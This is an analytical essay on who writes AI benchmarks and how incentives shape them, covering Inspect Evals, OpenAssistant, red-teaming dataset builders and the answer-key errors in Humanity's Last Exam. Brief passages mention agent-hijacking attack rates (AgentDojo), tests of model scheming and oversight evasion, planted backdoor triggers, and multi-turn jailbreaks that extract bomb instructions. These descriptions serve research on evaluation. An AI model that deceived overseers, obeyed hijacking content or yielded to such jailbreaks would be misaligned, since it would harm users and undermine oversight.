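The organizers keep a ranked list of evaluations they want. Besides the preference for major laboratories and academic groups, they look for tests that are well cited and hard enough to distinguish between the best models. They favor agent tasks over simple questions and answers. They also want a clear scope, a method they can verify and earlier results for comparison. Abbas and colleagues say they try to fill gaps in the least-covered areas, but volunteers who convert published tests can fill a gap only if someone else has already written a test for it.

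Quality control limits the volunteers further. They run leading models on part of the converted test and compare the results with the original scores, and a difference of more than 5% calls for an investigation. This check is a sensible way to catch programming errors, but it also means that a volunteer who rewrote the questions to suit her own patients or neighbors would soon have to explain the difference in scores.

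The current list supports this. UK AISI's *Evals* is a combined catalogue of tests that run on its software. Of the first 17 coding tests from Inspect Evals listed there, in alphabetical order, 16 link to a research paper. The topics therefore mostly reflect the preferences of the original authors and the organizers.

People who convert a test can still influence its scoring. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, tried to reconstruct published results for 124 evaluations in the collection and had enough evidence for only 14. One of them was AgentDojo, which measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent. Under the published counting method, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Another documented method gave 32.0% and 19.7% for the same outcomes, reversing the order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate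 under both. Qin and Tong treat the second method as disputed, so the example shows how much a small decision can affect results, not that the published ranking was wrong.

In 2025 the Inspect Evals collection had nine categories: agents, assistants, coding, cybersecurity, knowledge, mathematics, multimodal tasks (those that mix text and images), reasoning and safeguards. A hand count of the listing as stored in June 2026 gives 109 evaluations in 12 categories. The listing no longer had an agents category, but it had four new ones, including one for scheming, which covers tests of whether a model would deceive or evade the people overseeing it.

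| Category | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 21 |
| Reasoning | 20 |
| Safeguards | 15 |
| Coding | 14 |
| Cybersecurity | 10 |
| Assistants | 9 |
| Mathematics | 6 |
| Scheming | 6 |
| Multimodal | 4 |
| Bias | 2 |
| Personality | 1 |
| Writing | 1 |

The table counts each test once, though one has ten tasks and another has more than 100,000 questions. The headings are also loose. For example, a test of stereotypes is listed under safeguards, so there are more than two tests of bias.

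Safeguards, cybersecurity and scheming together make up 31 of the 109, as one might expect of a collection whose main funder is a government security institute. The large knowledge and reasoning sections seem to come more from academic research. They include BoolQ, DROP and CommonsenseQA, so the volunteers who converted these tests also carried over their American place names, football content and overrepresentation of men.

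Three tests in the knowledge section are mainly about medicine. One uses abstracts of biomedical papers, another uses professional board exams, and the third covers a range of healthcare scenarios, where a question about a missed dose would fit best. The collection also has a test of Ugandan culture and one based on Thailand's national school exams. Organizers who rely on published work can therefore cover non-Western subjects when somebody has published a test on them.

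Funding also affects whose contributions get in. In their 2025 appeal on Manifund, the maintainers said they had asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. They expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering hours they needed to answer contributors on time. They warned that without another $50,000, reviews of outside contributions might nearly stop. Individual grantmakers on the site covered the shortfall. In the simple model, a shortage of reviewers' time can lower the acceptance rate even if no one decides to be stricter.

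The appeal also lists the team, which is the closest thing to a full list of the project's gatekeepers. All six people had a background in software or data, and one had started as a volunteer before becoming a paid contractor. People with this background are more likely to notice a broken scoring program than an outdated medical answer key.

Inspect Evals switched to its register of outside repositories on May 8, 2026, after the collection had grown past 120 evaluations and maintainers found that thoroughly checking every submission caused too much delay. The register has four requirements, all technical, and most quality checks produce information for users instead of blocking a submission.

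This should make it easier for new authors to add a test, though the maintainers are considering minimum standards for the register. But changing the tests already in the main repository has become harder for outsiders. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now runs the project, accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to its package description, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Everyone else can report a problem and upload evidence of it.

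Abbas and colleagues warned in 2025 that a central repository could create "evaluation monocultures", in which everyone uses the same tests and overlooks the same abilities. The register could reduce that risk if it attracts people who write their own tests. If most entries are still conversions of tests from well-known papers, the register will mainly have changed where the code is kept.

### Which tests developers report

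Baack and colleagues also measured adoption by reading the announcements of 139 models released in 2025, where they found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a mathematics competition for high-school students called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks test mathematics, at least in part.

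Availability is a simpler explanation for the use of competition problems in AI evaluations than the taste of people who work in AI. Competitions supply new problems every year, written for students, with answers that a program can check. Testing advice on medicines as regularly would require paying pharmacists to write the questions and the marking scheme.

Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they evaluated their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. Outside criticism seems to have had little effect on which benchmarks developers cited. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse published evidence against many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, but more than 60% of the mentions of the exam came after that.

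None of the 231 benchmarks was about safety or bias. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the more technical documents where developers usually report such results, so this finding is about what developers advertise rather than what they test. It still matters to customers who read only the announcement.

### Benchmarks as structures of power

For some critics, the trouble lies in who sets the terms of evaluation. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft apply the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described several forms of oppression that can arise from ordinary institutions without anyone intending harm. They argue that four of them occur in AI benchmarking:

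- *Exploitation*: many researchers work to improve scores on tests they didn't choose, and rich companies gain most from the results.
- *Marginalization*: researchers who lack computing power, or who work on less common languages, get little recognition.
- *Powerlessness*: people take part but have no say over the rules.
- *Cultural imperialism*: one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everyone.

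Their clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it, and the two organizations didn't disclose the arrangement until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The mathematicians who wrote the questions were experts, but they didn't control who would see the questions or how the scores would be used.

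One objection is that anyone unhappy with the existing benchmarks can publish another, but Branford and Kraft observe that few of those become shared standards. Another objection is that leading research is simply expensive. They answer that it looks that way because the current benchmarks define progress as whatever large, costly models do best. This reply is less convincing, because a model that can repair software or answer a medical question is useful to people who don't follow benchmarks, and building one was expensive whatever the tests were.

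Their argument also assumes that developers collect less data about, say, African geography because popular benchmarks don't reward it, and nobody seems to have tested this. If a prominent benchmark added such questions, it would help to compare how models did on separate questions about the same region before and after the change. The evidence that popular benchmarks skew Western comes largely from the question-answering audit, which Kraft also led, so the two papers are not independent on that point.

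The Inspect Evals volunteers can fairly be called powerless in one respect, since they do much of the work but choose little of what the tests contain. It is harder to see them as oppressed, because they are engineers who signed up for five weeks, partly to learn a skill, and they can leave. "Oppressed" is a much better description of an underpaid annotator with no other source of income.

Cebrian and colleagues see an advantage in concentration, because widely shared tests let people compare models from many developers. The announcements suggest that developers often give up this advantage. If most of the tests they highlight appear in only one company's announcements, much of the power lies in choosing which results to publish, and less in writing tests that everyone has to pass. Recruiting a wider range of volunteers would add more kinds of questions to the repositories, but developers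 would still choose which results to publish.

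## What contributors say about themselves and their reasons

The audits count authors by employer and country, but researchers have to ask contributors to learn why they wrote a test or what they thought a good answer was.

### The OpenAssistant volunteers

OpenAssistant, a large, open volunteer effort to build a chatbot, did ask its contributors about themselves, though they produced training data, not tests. Over 13,500 people wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Volunteers could write a user's messages, write the assistant's replies, or rank other people's replies.

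The organizers announced a questionnaire in the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and got 270 responses. Of the respondents, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. About 41% had never contributed to a community project before. Respondents differed widely in education, knowledge of AI and stated motives.

The survey's respondents were self-selected. It reached about 2% of the volunteers, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that it favored people who used Discord and were active at the time. Even so, their limitations section applies the survey's figure of 89.1% men to annotators in general. The true share was probably somewhat lower if Discord regulars were more male than people who only used the website, but nobody measured this. If men were twice as likely as everyone else to answer, they would still make up about 80% of the volunteers. They would have to be about eight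 times as likely to answer for their true share to be only half.

A few heavy users contributed much of the data, so a survey biased toward active people may describe whoever wrote a typical message better than it describes the typical volunteer. The same bias makes the survey a poor guide to satisfaction. Over 95% of respondents said they were glad to have contributed, but anyone who hated the work had probably left before the questionnaire appeared.

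Publicity also affected who contributed. English and Spanish dominate the OpenAssistant data, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to promotion by well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community. In the simple model, this promotion raised one group's participation rate. Speakers of other languages may have been just as willing to help but may never have heard of the project.

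The organizers' rules also limited how much the volunteers' backgrounds mattered. The organizers told volunteers not to write requests that the assistant could only refuse, and not to try to get past its safeguards, so the data would contain few such requests whoever had joined. Replies about medicine had to warn of the dangers and tell the user not to act without a professional's opinion. A pharmacist who thought a short, plain answer about a missed tablet was safer than a string of warnings would still have had to include them.

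Volunteers earned points and leaderboard places, with more points for writing a reply than an opening question. Many of the points for a reply depended on how other volunteers ranked it. This probably discouraged spam, but it also rewarded replies that most volunteers liked, and most of them seem to have been young men.

Volunteers wrote so many opening questions that the organizers had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. When they released the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single question still waiting in that lottery. Many volunteers said replying was the most enjoyable task, but it took more effort and often some research. An open test suite could easily end up with a similar surplus of questions, because a scoring rule is usually harder to write than its question.

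Kilcher and colleagues sorted the English messages into 33 topics, which ranged from biology and cooking to music and quantum physics. The volunteers, though mostly young and male, evidently wrote about many subjects. But the researchers did not break the topics down by the writer's age or gender, so it is unclear whether older or female volunteers would have asked more about, say, medicines.

### People who build red-teaming datasets

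Interviews with people who build tests are more direct evidence. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to make a chatbot misbehave, for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

To find them, the researchers searched two public platforms for AI datasets and papers, and identified 107 suitable datasets and repositories. Universities alone produced 39, universities and companies together produced 34, and companies alone produced 19. Open-source communities produced the other 15, or about one in seven, even though anyone can publish on these platforms. The search left out work on security exploits and code, where such communities might be more active.

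The researchers then invited 76 people, starting with those whose datasets had the most downloads, stars and citations. Three of the 16 invited from industry agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60. The interviews therefore mostly cover academics with popular datasets. All 22 had a background in computer science, and they included 15 PhD students and one high school student.

Contributors' reasons varied. An entrepreneur in India got interested after seeing Reddit users share chats in which ChatGPT explained how to commit robbery. A student in Spain wanted to check models against the European Union's AI Act. A researcher in Singapore started with a competition and turned it into a larger project. He said he didn't much like work that consists of rewriting prompts, because it contributes little technically. If many academics feel the same way, they will prefer a new method of attack to a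 careful set of questions about an ordinary subject, even when the questions would be more useful to, for example, a hospital.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) found less career-minded motives in an earlier study, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They interviewed 28 people who had been attacking chatbots on their own initiative around the launch of ChatGPT, from professors to someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The interviewees mostly described curiosity and fun, with some concern about harm. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, but only four agreed to talk, so the sample is probably more male than the community was.

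Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also asked how people decided what counts as harm. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its categories. One student in the United States sampled mostly requests for illegal advice, which he called "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer about fake celebrity news. A scientist in Israel collected social stigmas from papers and by asking people, then kept the ones that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Another student, working outside his home country, couldn't decide whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful, because the two countries' laws differed.

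These are small decisions, and each is easy to defend, but other people then copy them. Two interviewees took their harmful requests from the same older dataset, AdvBench, so the idea of harm behind it now affects at least two other projects. Copying can also make coverage look wider than it is. One student found that a dataset with over 100 labeled harmful actions mostly contained rewordings of the same ones.

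Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked on single prompts, and three on longer conversations. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to build a bomb when someone asks directly, yet give the instructions after several messages that hide the purpose. The interviewees knew this, and several said so. Single prompts are easier to write, run and score, which may explain the preference better than any blind spot that computer scientists share.

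The lack of outside expertise is a more convincing weakness. None of the 22 had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. The researcher in Singapore pointed out that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making poison gas would work. A computer scientist can see that a model has answered the request, but may count a useless recipe as dangerous.

### Training and framing

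Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that people's training shapes how they understand red teaming. They placed 20 of the 22 people in a group that treated it as a search through a huge space of possible prompts for ones that break the model. People in this group cared about the rate of successful attacks and how much of the space they had covered. The other two treated it as classification, which meant detecting content that fit a definition of harm fixed in advance, and they measured success against labeled examples.

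The paper links the search view to a background in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and the classification view to a background in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The participants' descriptions of their expertise fit this poorly. Only two of the 22 named reinforcement learning. Fourteen named language models or NLP, and at least 12 of them must have been in the search group.

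A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Five people mentioned NLP by name, including both members of the classification group. If background made no difference, the chance that both would be among the five is 10 in 231, or about 4%. But patterns like this are easy to find after looking at the table, and the two researchers who sorted the interviews already knew each person's background.

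The projects may also explain the difference. One of the two was studying hate speech and the other chatbots that contradict themselves, and both problems call for labels. Someone trained in reinforcement learning might well have approached them the same way. Everyone in the sample was a computer scientist, so the interviews can't show how a nurse or a lawyer would have seen the task, which is the comparison that matters most for recruiting.

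### When raters disagree

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities and companies. The five disagreed about what to do when raters score the same response differently.

Two of the developers saw disagreement as a problem to fix. One had built a mental health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, so he held training sessions and group discussions and had the experts label the material several times. A third thought disagreement was a finding. She observed that stereotypes differ around the world, and wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of views instead of settling on one.

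Suppose ten raters judge a chatbot's reply to the question about a missed tablet. The reply says to take today's tablet as usual but doesn't ask which medicine it is. Six raters pass it and four fail it. If the developer sees this disagreement as a fault, she could drop the item, but over time that would remove the questions that need the most judgment. She could also have the raters talk until they agree, but the answer may then depend on who argues best. If she sees the disagreement as a finding, she could record that 60% passed the reply. That keeps the information, but the figure depends on who the raters were, and a group with more pharmacists might have produced 20%.

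Five developers are too few to show whether their backgrounds explain this split. The one who valued disagreement had been working on pluralism, which may have led her to that view or followed from it.

Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to. One had put his online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether anyone was using it, so he had little reason to keep improving it. The fifth, a developer with over ten years' experience, set an expiration date for each dataset he published. He mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, a topic that an older benchmark would miss no matter how varied its authors were.

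Li and colleagues warn that interviewees may want to appear competent. An interviewee's admission that they abandoned their benchmark is probably true, because it doesn't make them look competent. One developer's remark that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for publicity deserves more caution, because he was describing other people's motives.

### When an employer sets the scope

Volunteers can usually choose what to test, but Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) found in *Organization Matters* that employees often can't. Their 17 interviewees in China did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most were company employees, contractors or university researchers, and two were women.

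Some contributors worked from lists. An expert in risk management who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms. His expertise could help him find a clever prompt, but the list already defined what counted as a failure. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it.

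Timing and office politics narrowed the tests further. Eleven people said that red teaming started after developers had built the software, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One contractor said his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should be allowed to win. Another, who had worked on weather-forecasting software, said his team found a way to pause the sensors. Managers ordered the team to stop the attacks, and the defenders had no fix. The managers might describe these events differently, but people at different organizations gave similar accounts.

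Employers can also create a link between testers' demographics and the topics they test. A woman at an e-commerce company said that men had once done most of the checking of AI-generated pornography. Some of the men complained that it affected their private lives, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A comparison of testers' gender with their topics at that company would show a strong pattern, but the pattern would reflect these assignments rather than greater concern about pornography among women.

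Bringing in experts didn't always help. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot, but their standard clinical questionnaires confused or annoyed people when a chatbot asked the questions, so the company shortened them. The psychologists knew less about how people behave with chatbots than about patients, and a good test of the product would need both kinds of knowledge.

A volunteer has no boss who can tell her to let the defenders win. Organizers may still decide which tests they want, as Inspect Evals does with its ranked list of evaluations, but if they reject her test, she can publish it elsewhere. The work of Ren and colleagues is therefore better evidence about company testing than about open suites.

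### Newer surveys and private tests

No one seems to have published a survey of the people who write open evaluations, but two recent studies come fairly close. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) draws on interviews with ten people, most of whom develop or run evaluations. Seven were in the United States, but the paper omits their demographics to protect their anonymity. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 155 people, mainly about research that collects data from human participants, often to evaluate the output of AI models. Men made up 53.5% of the respondents, far below the 89.1% in OpenAssistant's survey, and 56.1% of the respondents were in Europe. The two surveys reached such different groups that the gap is little evidence of a change in the field. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in part of the survey.

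Better information is available about people who test models informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 unpaid volunteers from X and Reddit about "vibe-testing", which means trying a model with your own prompts and judging the results yourself. About 47% called themselves AI experts, another 47% had a technical background, and 6% were "somewhat technical".

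About 74% of them tried tasks from their own work, and 65% often tested coding, compared with 29% for learning or tutoring. When judging answers, 92% cared about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about whether the answer suited the way they work. 61% said published benchmarks fail to measure that fit well, and 27% said the same of trustworthiness or safety. The prominence of coding is unsurprising, since the researchers aimed their posts at a technical audience. Still, of these studies, this one shows most clearly that people draw tests from their daily lives, as the pharmacist did.

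Few of these private tests are likely to reach a public suite. Only 10% of respondents had a consistent set of prompts, and about half made them up as they went along. When the researchers asked permission to publish the prompts, 49% refused, 47% agreed if they could stay anonymous, and 4% wanted credit. That doesn't fit well with the idea that people contribute to build a reputation, although credit for one prompt in a research paper would do little to impress an employer.

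Itzhak and colleagues then tried to measure how much a tester's framing matters. They used language models to rewrite coding problems for four invented users, such as a statistics student new to programming, and to judge pairs of answers from each user's point of view. In one contest between two OpenAI models, one model's share of wins rose from 3% to 77% when the problems used the student's wording, but only to 6% with ordinary rewording. No real students took part, so the result may partly reflect stereotypes of beginners in the judges' training data. Still, it suggests that a change of author could alter a ranking even if the underlying task stayed the same.

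Interviews and questionnaires can't show on their own how much contributors' backgrounds change what they test. The student who collected requests for illegal advice can explain why he thought they mattered more than fake news about celebrities, and there is little reason to doubt him. But he can't tell us what he would have collected with a pharmacist's training, or whether a pharmacist would have made the same choice. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give people with different backgrounds the same instructions and count how often they write about each topic.

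## What happened when contributors were offered money, authorship or access

Organizers announce their rewards publicly, so researchers can compare the offer with the questions submitted, without relying on contributors to explain their own motives. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built from an open call in 2024. Its contributors wrote the test questions themselves, so this is evidence about test authors rather than raters or suppliers of training data.

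### How a question got into Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), lists contributors in order of how many of their questions were accepted.

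The prizes paid little for the work involved. About 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. Roughly 4% of those won anything, and the average payout across all of them was $38. Someone who spent a day on a question needed other income or good reason to expect a prize. Co-authorship was easier to win, and *Nature* published the paper in January 2026. That credit is valuable to a doctoral student but does little for a hospital pharmacist. The call did reach some people outside institutions, and four of the first ten contributors in *Nature*'s list are independent researchers.

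Contributors submitted each question with its answer, a detailed solution, the subject, and their name and affiliation. The rules required clear English and an answer short enough to grade automatically. They excluded open-ended questions, matters of interpretation and anything about weapons of mass destruction, and the reviewers' rubrics also excluded questions about ethics.

Several leading models then tried the question, and the organizers rejected it if they could answer it. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing, or below 20% with five options. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the author to change the question, for example by adding more options. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them.

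One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject then suggested improvements to each question. In a second round, organizers and reviewers approved the questions they wanted to keep. This left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organizers published 2,500. They held back a private set to detect models that do well only on the public questions. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, and the organizers later ran a bug bounty to find remaining errors.

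The pharmacist's question about a missed tablet would have failed because it needs a rubric rather than a short answer, and because the models would probably have answered it correctly.

### Why mathematics makes up 41% of the exam

Mathematics makes up 41% of the public questions. Biology and medicine together make up 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other subjects the remaining 9%.

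The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wanted a lot of mathematics in the exam, and write that it emphasizes "world-class mathematics problems" because these test reasoning that is useful in many fields. The rules and rewards also favored mathematics. A mathematician can write a problem without a laboratory, prove that the answer is right and reduce it to one number. A mathematician who finds a type of problem that the models get wrong can often write several more, and the author order rewarded people for doing so. The ban on open-ended questions largely kept out a doctor's hardest decisions, which usually involve incomplete information and a choice between reasonable treatments.

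It's hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. A breakdown of all 70,000 attempts by subject would help by showing whether mathematicians sent in more questions or just got more of them past the models and reviewers.

Outside mathematics, many contributors made their questions hard by choosing rare facts. One published question requires knowing how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. The organizers' guidelines explicitly allowed "trivia and local customs". A high score on such questions is still impressive, but it is weaker evidence that a model can help a biologist plan an experiment.

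### How a difficulty rule collects errors

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and an automatic difficulty check can't distinguish the two. HLE had 70,000 attempts, and 13,000 questions reached its reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the models never happened to make the same mistake as the question's writer, all 3,500 of those would pass the check and make up 27% of the questions that reached reviewers. This could happen even if no contributor wrote a trick question or cared about the prize.

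Rewards can make the problem worse, because a contributor who has watched the models answer three clear questions correctly has a strong reason to try something odder. One HLE question was about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and its answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid, and published estimates of Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that gives a more ordinary answer is marked wrong, so the question counts as difficult.

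Reviewers are supposed to catch such questions. Five minutes may be enough to spot a vague sentence, but not to check a claim about hummingbird tendons. Reviewers will struggle most with the obscure subjects that the difficulty rule favors.

The rule still spared reviewers from reading about 57,000 more submissions that models could already handle. It also made the finished exam hard enough to show later progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%, while GPT-5, released later, scored 25.3%.

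### The FutureHouse audit and the organizers' reply

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, began to doubt Humanity's Last Exam after testing one of its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in those subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. Human experts and FutureHouse's own research tools had checked the answers and their explanations against the literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also describes this combination of experts and tools. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

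One disputed pharmacy question was about how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer in the key was one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as applying the one-hour limit only to vials, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an ampule immediately. Such an error matters outside the exam too, since a model that gave the safer answer would have lost the point.

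FutureHouse had a stake in the result because its agents lose points whenever they contradict a wrong answer key. It also sells the ability to search published papers, so it benefits when answers are judged against them. This conflict of interest is a reason to want a second audit, though it doesn't make the ampule answer right.

The 3.7-point margin of error also looks too small. FutureHouse called it a 95% confidence interval, but by the usual formula an interval that narrow needs about 580 questions. HLE has only about 450 public questions in biology, medicine and chemistry, including some with images. The 3.7 points may be one standard error, in which case the 95% range would be about 22% to 36%. The interval could also be that narrow because FutureHouse corrected for sampling a large part of a small set.

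Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. They organized a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with the published answer about 18% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question that at least one expert disputed, a method they consider close to FutureHouse's. For the public exam as a whole, they put disagreement at 15.4%. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

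FutureHouse's 29% is the share of answers that its reviewers judged to be contradicted by published evidence, while the organizers' 18% is the rate at which experts disagreed with each other. The 18% is not an error rate, though news of the reply often treated it as one, because a lone dissenter may be mistaken and two experts can agree on a wrong answer. Much of the gap between the figures may come from how many people had to object to an answer, since changing that rule alone moved the organizers' figure by seven points.

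Phan and colleagues argue that such disagreement is normal on difficult tests, citing evidence that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. This is a fair point about medicine but a weaker defense of HLE, because the organizers had required unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. By that standard, a question on which experts disagree shouldn't have passed.

FutureHouse blamed the incentive behind the exam for the errors. Neither figure can establish that, because all the questions checked were written under the same prizes, difficulty rule and short review. To test it, researchers would need to give similar experts the same instructions, pay some a flat fee and others a prize for defeating the models, and have the same reviewers check both sets of questions. They would also have to vary the difficulty rule separately, since it would select for questions with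 wrong answer keys even if nobody were paid.

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), another test of graduate-level science, rewarded question writers for more than difficulty. They earned one bonus when a second expert reached the same answer, and another when skilled people from other fields got the question wrong. A writer whose answer key was wrong would usually miss the first bonus. GPQA also has errors, but its writers had a financial reason to be clear.

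### A second look at all 2,500 questions

*HLE-Verified*, a later and much larger check by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), covered the whole public exam. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

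Many of the revisions fixed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, so fewer than 1,143 answer keys were wrong. The change in models' scores gives a better idea of how many faults affected results. On text-only questions where the team had changed the wording or the key, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, or about 38 points. On all text-only questions, it rose by about 10 points. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only set. The same calculation for the six other models in the results gives between 24% and 29%.

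Roughly a quarter of the questions had a fault in the wording or answer key that the team thought worth fixing. In computer science, 95% of the wording problems were errors in notation or formatting, which have little to do with prizes.

The corrected questions were also easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 answered 52% of them correctly, compared with about 40% of the others, and all six other models also did better on the corrected questions, by 1 to 19 points. This would be expected if faulty answer keys had made ordinary questions look difficult. Another possible explanation is that the corrections lean toward what models tend to say, because Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers as evidence while checking the questions.

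One correction shows how an author's expertise can affect what counts as a good answer. A contributor asked about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both models were the same. The contributor's answer was less than 100%, because a graphics chip uses slightly different calculations for the two steps and rounds the results differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics. An engineer who has run the software might prefer the original answer, while a theorist might prefer the correction. The question should have specified whether it meant the acceptance rate in theory or in practice.

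### Access, bounties and commissions

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 along with Evals, an open repository of tests. It offered contributors a different reward, promising early access to GPT-4 for those who submitted good tests. Most developers were then on a waiting list to use the model in their own programs. The submission instructions favored tasks that people could do but GPT-4 or its predecessor could not, which was a looser difficulty rule than HLE's. Contributors who couldn't yet use GPT-4 could send a few examples for OpenAI to try.

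A simple test took only an evening to write, so more people could take part than in HLE. But they had to know how to use a code repository, and running the tests on OpenAI's models cost money. Access was also worth most to people who wanted to build software with GPT-4. These conditions would favor short tasks with exact answers, such as balancing chemical equations. Some contributors drew on knowledge unrelated to programming, and one test in the repository requires models to recognize real Belarusian words. In July 2023 OpenAI opened GPT-4 to paying developers in general, which left little reason to write a test to get access.

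Bounties for whole test suites reach a smaller group. In the SafeBench competition, which ran from 2024 to early 2025, the Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. Entrants had to build the benchmark before they knew whether they would win, so the competition suited research groups that would have written the paper anyway. The three top prizes went to Cybench, a set of hacking tasks; AgentDojo, the test of hijacked agents that is also in Inspect Evals; and BackdoorLLM, which covers hidden triggers planted in a model. All three are about security, although the competition was open to other safety topics. Academic security researchers already publish benchmarks, so they may have had more finished work to enter.

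With a grant, the funder takes more of the financial risk. In July 2024, Anthropic invited proposals and offered to pay outside organizations to develop evaluations. Successful applicants don't have to work unpaid for months, but they need time to write a proposal, evidence that they can carry it out and, usually, an organization to receive the money. The funder also chooses the topics in advance. Anthropic's priorities included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. A pharmacist with a good idea about missed doses could have applied, but the topic would have been far from those priorities.

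Epoch AI's FrontierMath is the clearest example of paid expert authorship. Each problem needed an answer that a program could check and a model couldn't easily guess. About 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems for the hardest tier, and they found ten that OpenAI's o4-mini model couldn't solve. Lyndie Chiou reported in *Scientific American* that the reward for each such problem was $7,500.

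That money could pay for a week or more of a mathematician's time, so participants didn't need an employer willing to fund the work. They did need an invitation, and they earned nothing for a problem that the model solved. The format also suited some kinds of mathematics better than others. A problem about counting objects can have one large number as its answer, but much of the work in other areas is finding proofs, which were far harder to grade automatically at the time.

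### Fewer people can write a question that passes

*Humanity's Last Exam* accepted only questions that models got wrong in 2024 or 2025. Models have improved so quickly that more than half of those questions would now be rejected. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the exam with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%.

The change was faster on FrontierMath. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September gives a score of 98%. A mathematician who accepted the Berkeley offer today would have to find a problem much harder than nearly all those her colleagues wrote for the top tier.

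Better models also change which questions get through. The table assumes that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and that the models always fail those 50.

| Correctly keyed questions the models can answer | Correctly keyed questions that pass | Wrongly keyed questions that pass | Wrong keys as a share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
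| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

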